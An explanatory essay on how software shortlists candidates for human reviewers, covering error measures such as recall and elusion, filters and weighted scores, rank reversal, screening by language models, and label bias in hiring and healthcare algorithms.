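# Algorithms that shortlist options for human decision-makers: how they work and where they fail

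## What a shortlisting system does and how its errors are counted

A shortlisting system is software that cuts a large set of candidates down to a few for a person to examine. The full set is the pool, the few are the shortlist, and the person who examines them and chooses is the reviewer. A candidate can be a person, a molecule, a document, a possible diagnosis or a course of action. *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) explains that organisations shortlist because close evaluation takes a lot of resources. They first screen the pool with less effort, then closely evaluate only the candidates that still look promising.

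Most people encounter such software in hiring. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% worked in organisations that used AI in human resources, and 27% reported it in recruiting. SHRM lists writing job adverts and scheduling interviews among the most common recruiting uses, along with screening and matching résumés, so at most 27% shortlist applicants with anything they would call AI. The panel is unweighted and describes its members better than employers at large. AI was used in human resources by 60% of organisations with 5,000 or more staff, against 33% of those with fewer than 100, so the survey also understates how often applicants encounter these tools if, as seems likely, the biggest employers draw the most applications. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*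 (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) repeats a much higher figure from an earlier source, that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to "screen or rank" applicants. Part of the gap may come from older keyword and sorting software that a recruiter would not describe as AI.

### The four steps

Suppose an employer has one vacancy and a thousand applications. The software first filters out everyone who lacks a fixed requirement, such as a nursing licence or the right to work in the country. It then scores the remaining applicants on how well they seem to fit the job. The employer sets a cutoff, either a minimum score or a number of places, and everyone below it is dropped. Finally, the software presents the rest to a recruiter, perhaps as a ranked list or with coloured flags beside the names.

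Bommasani and colleagues studied a shortlisting system from the vendor pymetrics, using data on more than 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games. A model turns their play into a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 becomes "do not recommend". Some employers prefer to see results as red, yellow and green, or in five tiers. On average, 41.8% of applications score below 0.5, and a hiring manager is unlikely to look at those again. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so at this rate about 1,400 would remain. That is far too many to interview, so the employer has to narrow the field again by some other means.

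Very different fields use the same four steps. A health insurer scores its members by predicted need and offers the highest scorers a place in an extra-care programme. A drug laboratory ranks a library of molecules by how strongly it predicts each will bind to a protein, then makes and tests a small batch from the top. Researchers reviewing everything published on a treatment use software to sort thousands of abstracts by likely relevance before they start reading.

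In the general form given by Wang and colleagues, each candidate has recorded features, *x*, and a label, *y*, which is 1 if the candidate is qualified and 0 if not. A qualified candidate has the target, meaning the quality the decision-maker wants, whether or not the system detects it. A function *f* turns the features into a score *f(x)* between 0 and 1, and a policy turns the scores of the whole pool into a yes or no for each candidate. An ideal policy would list only candidates with *y* = 1, but this is possible only if the features determine the label. They rarely do. Two applicants with identical records get identical scores even if one would do the job well and the other badly. Wang and colleagues therefore aim for the smallest list that contains, on average, at least a chosen number of qualified candidates. The method still makes some errors, and how many it makes and where they occur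 remain open questions.

### Systems that look similar

In 1978 the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels of automation that designers still use. At the lowest level, as reprinted in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer offers no help. At the second it offers the complete set of alternatives, at the third it "narrows the selection down to a few", and at the fourth it suggests one. At the top it decides and acts alone. Shortlisting is the third level, and it is common among systems for exploring data. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) placed 36 such systems on the same scale and found that 20 offered the user a few options.

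Shortlisting differs in scale from advice on a single case, such as a program that reads one X-ray and suggests one diagnosis. The doctor sees the whole case and can disagree with the suggestion, whereas a recruiter with a shortlist sees only part of the pool.

The scale distinguishes shortlisting less clearly from a fully automated decision. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* criticizes the scale for having only one dimension, which implies that more automation must mean less human control. Shortlisting shows why one dimension is too few, because a person decides among the applicants on the list, but in a high-volume process the software has in effect already rejected everyone below the cutoff.

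A recommender system, such as one that suggests films, also ranks a large pool and shows the top of it, but it is built to predict what the user will like. The user is the authority on whether a suggestion was good and can keep searching if it was not. With a shortlist, whether an applicant can do the job or a patient needs care does not depend on the reviewer's taste, and the reviewer may be wrong about it.

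### Two errors with different fates

A shortlisting system can include an unqualified candidate or leave out a qualified one. Recruiters read the files of shortlisted candidates, so they can catch the first error within a few minutes, though they sometimes miss it. The second error normally goes unnoticed because no one opens the candidate's file, and the employer's records show an ordinary rejection.

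A perfect reviewer could therefore remove every unqualified name from the shortlist but could not add any name that the system left out.

People do sometimes look below the cutoff. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work on smaller applicant pools in which applicants ranked in the bottom half reached the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time. How often this happens depends on the number of applications and on what the screen shows. Lower-ranked applicants have a better chance when a recruiter can scroll down the whole list than when the lower half is hidden.

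A wrong omission can harm one party much more than another. An employer with one vacancy and plenty of good people on the list may lose very little, but the applicant left off loses the chance of getting the job. In other settings, the decision-maker needs all or nearly all of the qualified candidates. For example, a lawyer with a duty to hand over all the relevant emails cannot excuse missing some by pointing to those she found.

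### Counting the errors in a pool of 1,000

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 140 of them are qualified. The system lists 150 people, of whom 80 are qualified.

| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the shortlist | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Rejected | 60 | 790 | 850 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The share of the pool that is qualified, 140 in 1,000 or 14%, is the base rate. Three other measures describe the list:

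- Precision is the share of the shortlist that is qualified: 80 / 150, or 53%.
- Recall is the share of all qualified candidates that reach the shortlist: 80 / 140, or 57%.
- The false omission rate is the share of rejected candidates who were qualified: 60 / 850, or about 7%.

A vendor could truthfully say that the system was right about 93% of the people it rejected, and a critic could say just as truthfully that it lost 43% of the qualified applicants. Both figures are based on the 60 qualified applicants it rejected, who made up 7% of the 850 people rejected and 43% of the 140 people qualified. The percentages differ so much because qualified applicants are scarce, which makes the rejected group six times as large as the qualified group.

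The vendor's figure is less impressive than it sounds. If the employer picked 150 applicants at random, the list would include 21 qualified people on average and miss 119, yet about 86% of the rejections would be correct. Overall accuracy overstates the system's performance even more. The system classified 870 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, but rejecting everyone would classify 860 correctly. Precision and recall show the improvement over chance much more clearly, since random selection would average about 14% precision and 15% recall.

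In the next table, only the applicant pool changes. The system still shortlists 57% of the qualified applicants and 8% of the unqualified ones in every row.

| Qualified among 1,000 | Length of list | Precision | Rejections that are correct | Qualified applicants lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91 | 13% | 99% | 43% |
| 140 | 150 | 53% | 93% | 43% |
| 500 | 326 | 88% | 68% | 43% |

In the top row, the system is right about 99% of its rejections and still loses the same share of good people. This case is realistic, since relevant papers can make up less than 1% of the pool in searches of the medical literature. The percentage of rejections that are correct therefore means little without the base rate.

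Recall also depends on the base rate when the number of places is fixed. With 500 qualified applicants and 150 places, even a faultless system would have to leave out 70% of the qualified applicants.

Measured recall also depends on where the counting starts. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), on searching electronic archives for documents that a party to a lawsuit must hand over, defines recall over the entire collection, whatever mix of keyword search, software ranking and manual reading did the culling. In the hiring example, suppose that the filter removed 20 of the 60 lost applicants before scoring. A vendor that counted only from the scoring step would leave out those 20 and report 80 out of 120, or 67%. The shares kept at successive steps multiply, so if a keyword search keeps half the relevant documents and a ranking tool then finds 70% of those, the two together find 35%.

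All these calculations depend on knowing that there are 60 qualified people among the rejected. In practice, somebody has to estimate that number, usually by checking a sample. Document reviewers call the false omission rate "elusion", which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines as the proportion of relevant documents in the unreviewed part of the collection. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of it. Suppose the employer rereads 100 of the 850 rejected applications and finds 7 good ones. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 14%, which corresponds to between 25 and 120 missed applicants and recall between 40% and 76%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* makes the same criticism of samples of 385 and even 2,400 documents, arguing that they may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

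A sample of the rejects can contain no good candidates even when the process has lost some at another stage. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article published by ACEDS, a professional association for e-discovery specialists, reports a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. Software ranked the documents, and contract reviewers marked the ones it put forward as relevant or not. A sample of the documents the software had discarded contained nothing relevant, which implied recall of 100%. An expert then judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the process had handled each document, and that gave a recall of 64%. The software had put the missing documents forward, but the human reviewers had marked them as irrelevant. The article's author, Douglas Forrest, works for an e-discovery firm and advises plaintiffs, who gain from stricter checks, so his general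 warnings deserve some skepticism. Even so, an estimate of recall for the whole process needs a sample from every stage where a good candidate could have dropped out.

### The case for shortlisting

Few organisations can read every application carefully, though a system that loses 43% of qualified applicants looks hard to defend against that standard. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) draws on work with the human-resources staff of a large European company, who aimed to spend one minute on each candidate. At that pace, reviewing the 2,404 applications for an average pymetrics position would take forty hours. Bommasani and colleagues call manual review of so many applications infeasible. That is a little strong for a single vacancy, since forty hours is one working week, but the employer would get only a brief look at each applicant.

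Candidates would not get equal attention, either. Alvarez and colleagues found that the staff sorted candidates by the fields the hiring platform offered, such as last name, and went through them in that order. Some searched the whole pool and others only part of it, and the aim was to find people who met the minimum requirements more than to find the best. Anyone who comes after the point where a recruiter stops could be wrongly omitted, even with no algorithm involved. Order also affects the candidates who are read. Alvarez and colleagues cite a study of college admissions officers in which an applicant fared better after a run of weak files than after strong ones, and another in which alphabetical order shifted the grades of students whose homework was equally good. They also simulated a screener who tires and grows inconsistent, which shows what fatigue could do to a shortlist but not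 how much it does in a real office.

The pool of 1,000 shows roughly how much the software helps. A recruiter with perfect judgement who had time to read 150 applications, taken in alphabetical order, would find about 21 qualified people. With the system's list, she would find 80 in the same reading time. To find 80 on her own, she would have to read about 570 applications. She would still miss 60 qualified people, the same number the software misses, all of them later in the alphabet.

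Those 60 would at least be a fairly arbitrary group, and a different sort order would spare many of them. Software that gives the same record the same score every time removes this element of chance, but if it undervalues some kind of experience, it does so for every applicant who has it.

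## How criteria are specified: filters, weights, examples and instructions

The weight a system gives to a particular kind of experience depends on how the employer specifies its criteria. The employer can set fixed requirements, or assign points to each quality and add them up. It can also give the software examples of good candidates to learn from, or describe the right candidate to a language model in ordinary words. Many systems combine these methods, and each method misses good candidates for different reasons.

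### Hard filters

A hard filter rejects every candidate who lacks a fixed requirement, regardless of their other qualifications. Filters are easy to run and explain, and they suit absolute requirements, such as a nurse's licence. They work badly when an employer treats a rough sign of ability as an absolute requirement. If the rule is five years' experience, an applicant with four years and eleven months is rejected just like one with none.

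Small losses from individual filters can also add up. Suppose a vacancy has ten requirements, and each wrongly excludes 5% of suitable applicants. If the errors are independent, only about 60% of suitable applicants (0.95 to the tenth power) pass all ten, so the filters together exclude about 40%. The total loss depends heavily on how the errors overlap. It is only 5% if every requirement excludes the same people, and 50% if each excludes a different 5%.

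*An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) tested software that checked 16 research papers that experts had judged eligible against four criteria. In the most lenient version, each criterion looked tolerable on its own, passing between 75% and 87.5% of the papers, but only 8 of the 16 passed all four. If errors on the four criteria were independent, 7.5 papers would be expected to pass, though with so few papers the close match may be luck. A stricter version passed only 2.

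The best-known account of filters in hiring is *Hidden Workers: Untapped Talent*, published in September 2021 by Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School with colleagues there and at the consultancy Accenture. It describes recruiting before chatbots came into general use. It draws on surveys of more than 8,000 "hidden workers", such as carers, veterans and people with criminal records, and more than 2,250 executives, according to American City & County's *Recruiting ‘hidden workers’ can help public administrators fill vacancies, improve productivity*. The surveys covered Germany, the UK and the US, according to Accenture's *The looming crisis of hidden workers*.

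Fuller told the Harvard Gazette, in *Answer to U.S. labor shortage? ‘Hidden’ workforce* (2021), that half of US companies filtered out anyone who had been out of work for the past six months or had a longer gap in their work history. Keyword filters had a similar effect on veterans, because the armed forces describe skills in different words from the ones employers search for. The study put the hidden workforce in the United States at 27 million, but this is not a count of people whom software rejected. The largest group was people not in employment, education or training, many of whom may never have applied.

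Fuller attributes the survival of poor filters to how job descriptions are written and how recruiters are rewarded. Recruiters write the descriptions with little input from the supervisors concerned and seldom update them. Employers reward recruiters for filling posts quickly and cheaply, and do not check whether the person hired became productive or stayed. Recruiters therefore have no way to find out from this process that a filter is excluding good people.

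One partial remedy is to let candidates miss one requirement. If the employer in the example accepts anyone who meets at least nine of the ten, the share of suitable people it rejects falls from 40% to about 9%. More unsuitable people also get through, so this only makes sense for requirements that are not absolute.

Adding a requirement can raise the share of wrong items on a shortlist. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) considers choosing items whose true value lies between two limits, as when a laboratory wants molecules that dissolve in fat moderately well. Suppose the laboratory lists 100 molecules predicted to be above the lower limit and another 100 predicted to be below the upper limit, and 30 on each list are wrong. It then keeps the 50 molecules that are on both lists. A molecule that is really below the lower limit is also below the upper one,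 so it can be wrong on the first list but belong on the second. If 10 wrong molecules from each list are among the 50, then 20 of the 50 are wrong, or 40%. In one of the paper's simulations, up to 30% of the selected items were allowed to be wrong, but with one of the simpler methods compared, 37.7% were.

### Weighted scores

Fuller wanted screening software that was more nuanced than a yes or no on each requirement. The usual way to get this is a weighted sum. The system puts every criterion on a common scale, multiplies each candidate's value by a weight for that criterion, and adds up the results:

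score = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here *r* is the candidate's value on a criterion, *w* is the weight, and the weights add up to 1. A candidate who narrowly misses one criterion now loses a few points instead of being rejected outright.

A weighted sum can let strengths hide a serious weakness. For example, if four criteria are marked out of 10 and weighted equally, a candidate with marks of 10, 10, 10 and 0 beats one with 7 on all four by 7.5 to 7, even if the zero is for patient safety. Multiplying the marks and taking the fourth root, which returns the result to the same scale, gives 0 and 7. This penalises the weakness but ignores the first candidate's three 10s. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, proposes a compromise that pulls each mark towards the candidate's own average before adding, which gives about 6.0 and 7 in this example. Whether the compromise is right depends on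 the job. If a zero for safety is disqualifying, a filter on that criterion is simpler and easier to defend.

Weighted sums also need a common scale, because years of experience and test marks cannot be added as they stand. A common method is to rescale to the pool's own minimum and maximum. The lowest value in the pool becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and everything else falls in proportion:

*r* = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

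Suppose an employer has one place and gives experience and a skills test equal weight. Three people apply, and then a fourth.

| Candidate | Years of experience | Test mark | Score with three applicants | Score with four applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 0.917 | 0.583 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0.833 | 0.611 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 27 | 0 | – | 0.5 |

With three applicants, A has the most experience and scores 1 for it and 5/6 for the test, an average of 0.917. B scores 6/9 and 1, an average of 0.833, so A wins the place. Then D applies, with 27 years' experience and a test mark of zero. D does not win, but the top of the experience scale moves from 9 years to 27, so A's three-year lead over B shrinks from a third of the scale to a ninth. B's one-mark lead in the test is still worth a sixth, so B now wins the place, although both applicants' experience and test marks are the same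 as before.

Even an applicant who is worse than the others on every criterion can do this. If D had never applied and C had scored 4 on the test, C would still be worse than A and B on both criteria. The test scale would then run from 4 to 6, so B's one-mark lead over A would be worth half the scale, and B would beat A by 0.833 to 0.75.

A simple remedy for such reversals is to use scales that do not depend on who is in the pool, such as absolute reference values, as Mazurek and Calvo (2025) recommend in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*. The employer might decide in advance that experience counts from 0 to 10 years, with anything more treated as 10, and that the test counts from 0 to 6. A then beats B no matter who else applies. If the employer sets the experience scale at 0 to 30 years instead, B always beats A. The order changes when the top of the experience scale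 is 18 years, where three years of experience count exactly as much as one test mark. "Equal weights" therefore means very little until the scales are fixed, and if the employer leaves them to the pool, the value of a year of experience depends on who applies.

### The dispute over rank reversal

Decision analysts call this change of order rank reversal, and they have argued about it for decades. The argument began with the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used method that scores options by comparing them two at a time. In 1983 Belton and Gear showed that adding a clearly inferior option, or a near copy of an existing one, could change the order of the others. As Mazurek and Calvo recount, Saaty and Vargas replied that a change in the options may legitimately change the decision, though they also proposed a variant less sensitive to additions. Dyer thought the reversals violated a basic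 principle, that a preference between two options should not depend on an irrelevant third.

Some type of reversal occurs in virtually every method for ranking on several criteria, according to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023). *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (Cabral, Giarda and colleagues, 2025) traces the more recent positions on reversals. Wang and Triantaphyllou regarded them as irregularities that a reliable method should not show. Figueira and Roy disagreed, arguing that there is no true ranking to discover and that instability reflects how loosely the data determine an order. Yang set the philosophical question aside and proved that particular methods stay stable.

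Each side is right about a different kind of choice. If a laboratory is choosing a batch of molecules to test, a near copy of one already on the list adds little information, so its arrival can reasonably change which others are worth testing. In the hiring example, D's application gives the employer no information about whether A or B would do the job better. A would have good reason to complain about the reversal, because it comes only from the arithmetic.

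Cabral and colleagues also tested how often the problem occurred in 27 examples reproduced from published methods. When they made the losing options worse, the winner still won in 26 of the 27. They then ran each method on every pair of options separately. In 4 examples the pairs formed a loop, with one option beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first. In 13 examples, the pairwise results failed to reproduce the original ranking. For a shortlist, this last result matters more than the first, because the order around the cutoff determines who is included. The examples are published demonstrations, though, so they cannot show how often working systems have the problem.

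The numbers that go into such a method can be as arbitrary as the scale. Mazurek and Calvo examine a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared 20 features of a planned space station, two at a time, saying only which was more important or that they were equal. NASA's manual coded "more important" as 2. Using the first six features, Mazurek and Calvo found that trash removal ranked above a room table when they coded "more important" as 2 but below it when they coded it as 6, even though the astronauts' judgements were the same. Another standard calculation, based on geometric means, ranked the two features equal whichever number they used.

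### Leaving the weights out

An algorithm can discard some candidates without using weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto set. In the example, A, B and D all dominate C, but none of those three dominates another, so they form the Pareto set. Changing the scales used for the criteria doesn't change this result.

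The Pareto set quickly becomes too large to be a shortlist as criteria are added. If 1,000 candidates had unrelated scores with no ties, the set would contain on average about 7 of them with two criteria, 29 with three and 157 with five. Many in the set would be like D, outstanding on one criterion and poor on the rest.

Removing dominated options can also leave out people who belong on the list. Cabral and colleagues describe the usual reasoning, that a dominated option can never be the best under any reasonable preferences. This reasoning is sound when the task is to pick one option. But an applicant slightly worse than A on both criteria might be the second-best person in the pool, and an employer with ten interview slots would want to see both, especially if A might turn the job down.

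### Learning from examples

An employer who cannot choose a weight for experience may still be able to identify people who did well. Machine learning uses such examples, so nobody has to write a rule or set a weight. The software receives records of past candidates, each with a label such as "good" or "not good". It finds which features tend to go with the "good" label, then gives high scores to new candidates who have them.

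Someone has to decide who counts as good, and that decision is the criterion. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, uses an example from Barocas and Selbst in which a good employee might be the one who sells the most or the one who is never late. Suppose a company's best salesperson lives far from the office and often arrives late because of the trains. Software trained on the company's records will learn to look for people like her if the label is sales, but to avoid them if the label is punctuality. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that when poorer people and people with an immigrant background live further out on average, the punctuality label puts them at a disadvantage even if they do better work.

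The label may also record a past decision about a person rather than how that person turned out. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to help sort its applicants. Its examples were the school's own admission files, so a positive case was an applicant the selectors had admitted. The selectors had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias, "merely reflecting that already in the system", as a medical journal noted at the time. Such a program can look accurate when judged by how well it matches past decisions. Whether admission is a fair proxy for becoming a good doctor is a separate question.

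A critic can read a filter or a weighted sum and object to the rule, but for criteria learned from examples, the critic has to ask what qualified someone as a positive example. For the pymetrics games, the positive examples are current employees of the firm that is hiring.

Examples can also be combined with written criteria. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) describes a system that selects sample résumés and gives them to a language model, along with a description of the role it should play and criteria for judging quality. The choice of samples still affects the standard being applied, but an outsider can read the part that is written down.

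### Written instructions to a language model

A language model can screen candidates without training examples from the employer. Someone writes the criteria in a prompt, the software adds a résumé or an abstract, and the model returns a verdict or a score. Screening this way is cheap. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites a figure of 89 seconds for a person to screen one research paper. Its benchmark holds 34,528 papers from 24 published reviews, so a person would need about 36 hours to screen an average review at that speed. One of the tested models did the same job for about $12.

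Written criteria leave gaps, and the model's output depends on how it fills them. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model used on the freelance marketplace they studied. They created 10,800 artificial profiles of software developers and 16 job briefs, covering every combination of the qualities they wanted to test. They then asked the model to rate each freelancer's likelihood of being hired on a ten-point scale, so that they could calculate how much each quality changed the score.

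The model behaved much like a weighted sum, since simple addition explained 90% of the variation in its scores, but nobody had set the weights. Too little experience lowered a freelancer's score by 2.25 points, having no track record on the platform by 1.2, and wanting to work remotely when the brief asked for someone on site by 0.5. A mismatch over part-time work lowered it by only 0.09, which was indistinguishable from zero. One of the model's explanations was that the "schedule can be adjusted during negotiations". The client had stated preferences about both location and part-time work in the brief, but the model in effect applied only the first.

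The model also took points off freelancers who charged less than the client had offered. One of its explanations was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", although the profile stated the freelancer's experience. Some clients might agree with that inference, but none had asked the model to make it. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the task may have contributed, because the likelihood of being hired is not quite the same as suitability. When they asked the model to rank profiles side by side, the weights shifted again, towards skills and towards social and demographic characteristics.

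Other studies show models applying criteria too literally. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) compares models with human raters at choosing papers for a review. When a paper on estimating the effort of software projects did not mention expert judgement in its title or abstract, the human raters kept it in case it was relevant, but the model excluded it. In a review concerned with participation, models excluded papers about disengagement because the abstracts did not use words such as "participation" or "contribution". These errors resemble those of a keyword filter, even though people adopt models largely because they can recognise the same idea in different words.

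Even when the criteria are clear, models can fail to identify the better of two similar candidates. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested whether models chose the more qualified of two candidates. Most scored above 0.95 on the paper's measure of validity when the résumés differed clearly, but many fell below 0.90 when the résumés were most alike. Larger and newer models did better, though not perfectly. For most models, the main error was declining to choose when one candidate was better. Candidates near a cutoff tend to be similarly qualified, so the comparisons that determine who is shortlisted would be difficult ones.

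Huotala and colleagues found worse results. Averaged over the 24 reviews, nine models missed 49% of the relevant papers. The share missed ranged from 18% in one review to 85% in another, which is wider than the gap between the best and worst models. On a smaller sample, eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did only slightly better than older ones. These results suggest that the choice of model matters less than the criteria and the subject. Some papers may have been missed because the models were given only titles and abstracts, and some criteria depend on facts that abstracts leave out.

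Huotala and colleagues rewrote the criteria for seven of the more troublesome reviews to see whether clearer wording would help. They spelled out abbreviations, because "CI" can mean continuous integration or confidence interval, and split long criteria into separate rules. They removed anything that a title and abstract could not confirm, such as the place of publication, and made negative rules positive because they had seen models mishandle negation. They added definitions of vague terms from the original reviews where available, but otherwise kept the wording as close to the original as they could. Recall improved slightly and the overall effect was modest, which suggests that unclear wording was not the main problem. Rewriting takes little enough effort to be worth doing, but it will not make a model that misses half the relevant papers find nearly all of them.

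Huotala and colleagues also had the models judge each criterion separately, then combined the answers with a fixed rule. Performance fell only slightly, and a reviewer could see which criterion had excluded a paper. But if a paper must meet every criterion to be included, the written instructions work as a series of hard filters, and their errors compound in the same way.

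## Proxy criteria: when the measure is not the goal

A system can apply its criteria perfectly and still list the wrong people if the criteria measure something other than what the decision-maker wants. An employer wants someone who will do the job well. Nobody can observe that when the applications arrive, so the software predicts a proxy, which is something the employer records, such as sales or punctuality.

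Every proxy misses its target by some amount, and the harm depends on whom the errors affect. Suppose a hospital uses patients' medical bills as a proxy for how ill they are. If bills are too high or too low at random, the errors tend to cancel out when software learns from thousands of patients. But if patients without a car see a doctor half as often as equally ill patients who have one, their bills will be consistently too low, and the software will learn to score them as healthier than they are. This is label bias, in which the gap between the proxy used as a label (here, the bill) and the target differs systematically across candidates.

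Writers on discrimination also use "proxy" for a feature that reveals a protected characteristic, as a first name can reveal an applicant's sex. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way. Calling such a feature a "stand-in" is clearer because it separates two problems that need different remedies. Deleting first names from résumés, for example, does not correct a biased label.

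False labels and stand-ins for group membership make each other worse. Ceccon and colleagues damaged the training data in seven datasets and tested the models on undamaged data. Removing some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume. Changing some of the group's good labels to bad ones could do far more harm, especially when the data contained strong stand-ins. This is probably because the false labels train a model to mark the group down, and the stand-ins allow it to identify the group's members.

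### Medical costs in place of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to shortlist patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product, using its inputs, its scores and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

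The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and referred the others above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

The scores predicted cost well for both groups. In the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But the scores underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. At the cutoff score for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with equal scores.

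The scores could predict cost accurately and still underestimate how ill Black patients were, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble travelling to appointments or getting away from work and children. They also cite evidence that Black patients trust the health system less and that some doctors perceive them differently.

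To estimate the effect on the shortlist, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, data that no software could have had in advance. The 46.5% is therefore a better measure of the disparity than of what an improved product could achieve.

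Their experiments with other labels are more informative about that. They trained three models the same way, changing only the outcome each one predicted. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
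| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by less than five percentage points in the costs and illness they capture, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles. A developer who compared only their overall performance could easily have thought the choice of label didn't matter.

Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score level, 26.9% would have been Black.

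Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, keeping the inputs and the training method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The new label was still an experiment when the paper appeared, and the researchers hoped to include it in a later version of the product.

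New York's insurance and health regulators responded within days. They wrote to UnitedHealth Group, the company behind the software, Impact Pro, and told it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. According to Government Technology, the company replied that the study had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true, and would be a good defence of a tool for setting next year's budget, but it did not address the objection that the sickest patients were missing from the list.

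Later researchers have looked for ways to detect a biased label before anyone builds a product on it. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) tested one method on the care-management data, using only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and estimated how many records it needed to learn each group. If Black and White patients labelled "high risk" are alike, the two numbers should be similar. One group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other when the label was total cost, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions. The method can therefore help developers detect a biased label, but because it only compares groups, it could miss one that was equally wrong for everyone.

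### When more data makes the shortlist worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more information to compensate for a biased label can make matters worse. Its main example is the software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The target is future offending, but the available label is future arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol.

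Suppose the average person in each of two districts commits four offences a year, and police make an arrest for half the offences in the first district and a quarter in the second. Two defendants, one from each district, were both arrested twice last year. Leaving chance aside, the first committed four offences and the second committed eight. If unusual behaviour tends to move halfway back to the average, they will commit four and six next year. Police will then arrest the first defendant twice and the second 1.5 times on average, even though the second commits more offences.

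A model that has only the arrest records gives the two defendants the same score. If the developer adds the district, the model predicts arrests more accurately but gives the higher score to the defendant who will commit fewer crimes. The developer's tests count arrests, so the change looks like an improvement.

According to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, a feature should be left out if, among candidates who are alike on everything else in the model, it is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the target, or the reverse. It should also be left out if it is unrelated to the target among those candidates. They prove that leaving it out in these cases reduces the average squared error on the target, assuming that the prediction rises or falls in a straight line with the feature.

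The reason is clearer from the general result, which does not need the straight line. Adding a feature changes the average squared error on the target by

*S* − 2*C*

Here *S* is the variance that the feature adds to the predictions for candidates who previously had the same score. *C* is the covariance between those new predictions and the target, which is positive if they move in the right direction. *S* is positive whenever the feature changes anything, so a feature with zero or negative *C* always does harm. A feature with positive *C* also does harm if *C* is less than half of *S*.

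Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate their confidential patient records. They trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 predictors, covering current health, past spending and demographic details such as race, sex and age. The other used only the 128 predictors about current health. They then counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. For every size of programme they tried, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects how easily a patient gets care, which the programme should ignore.

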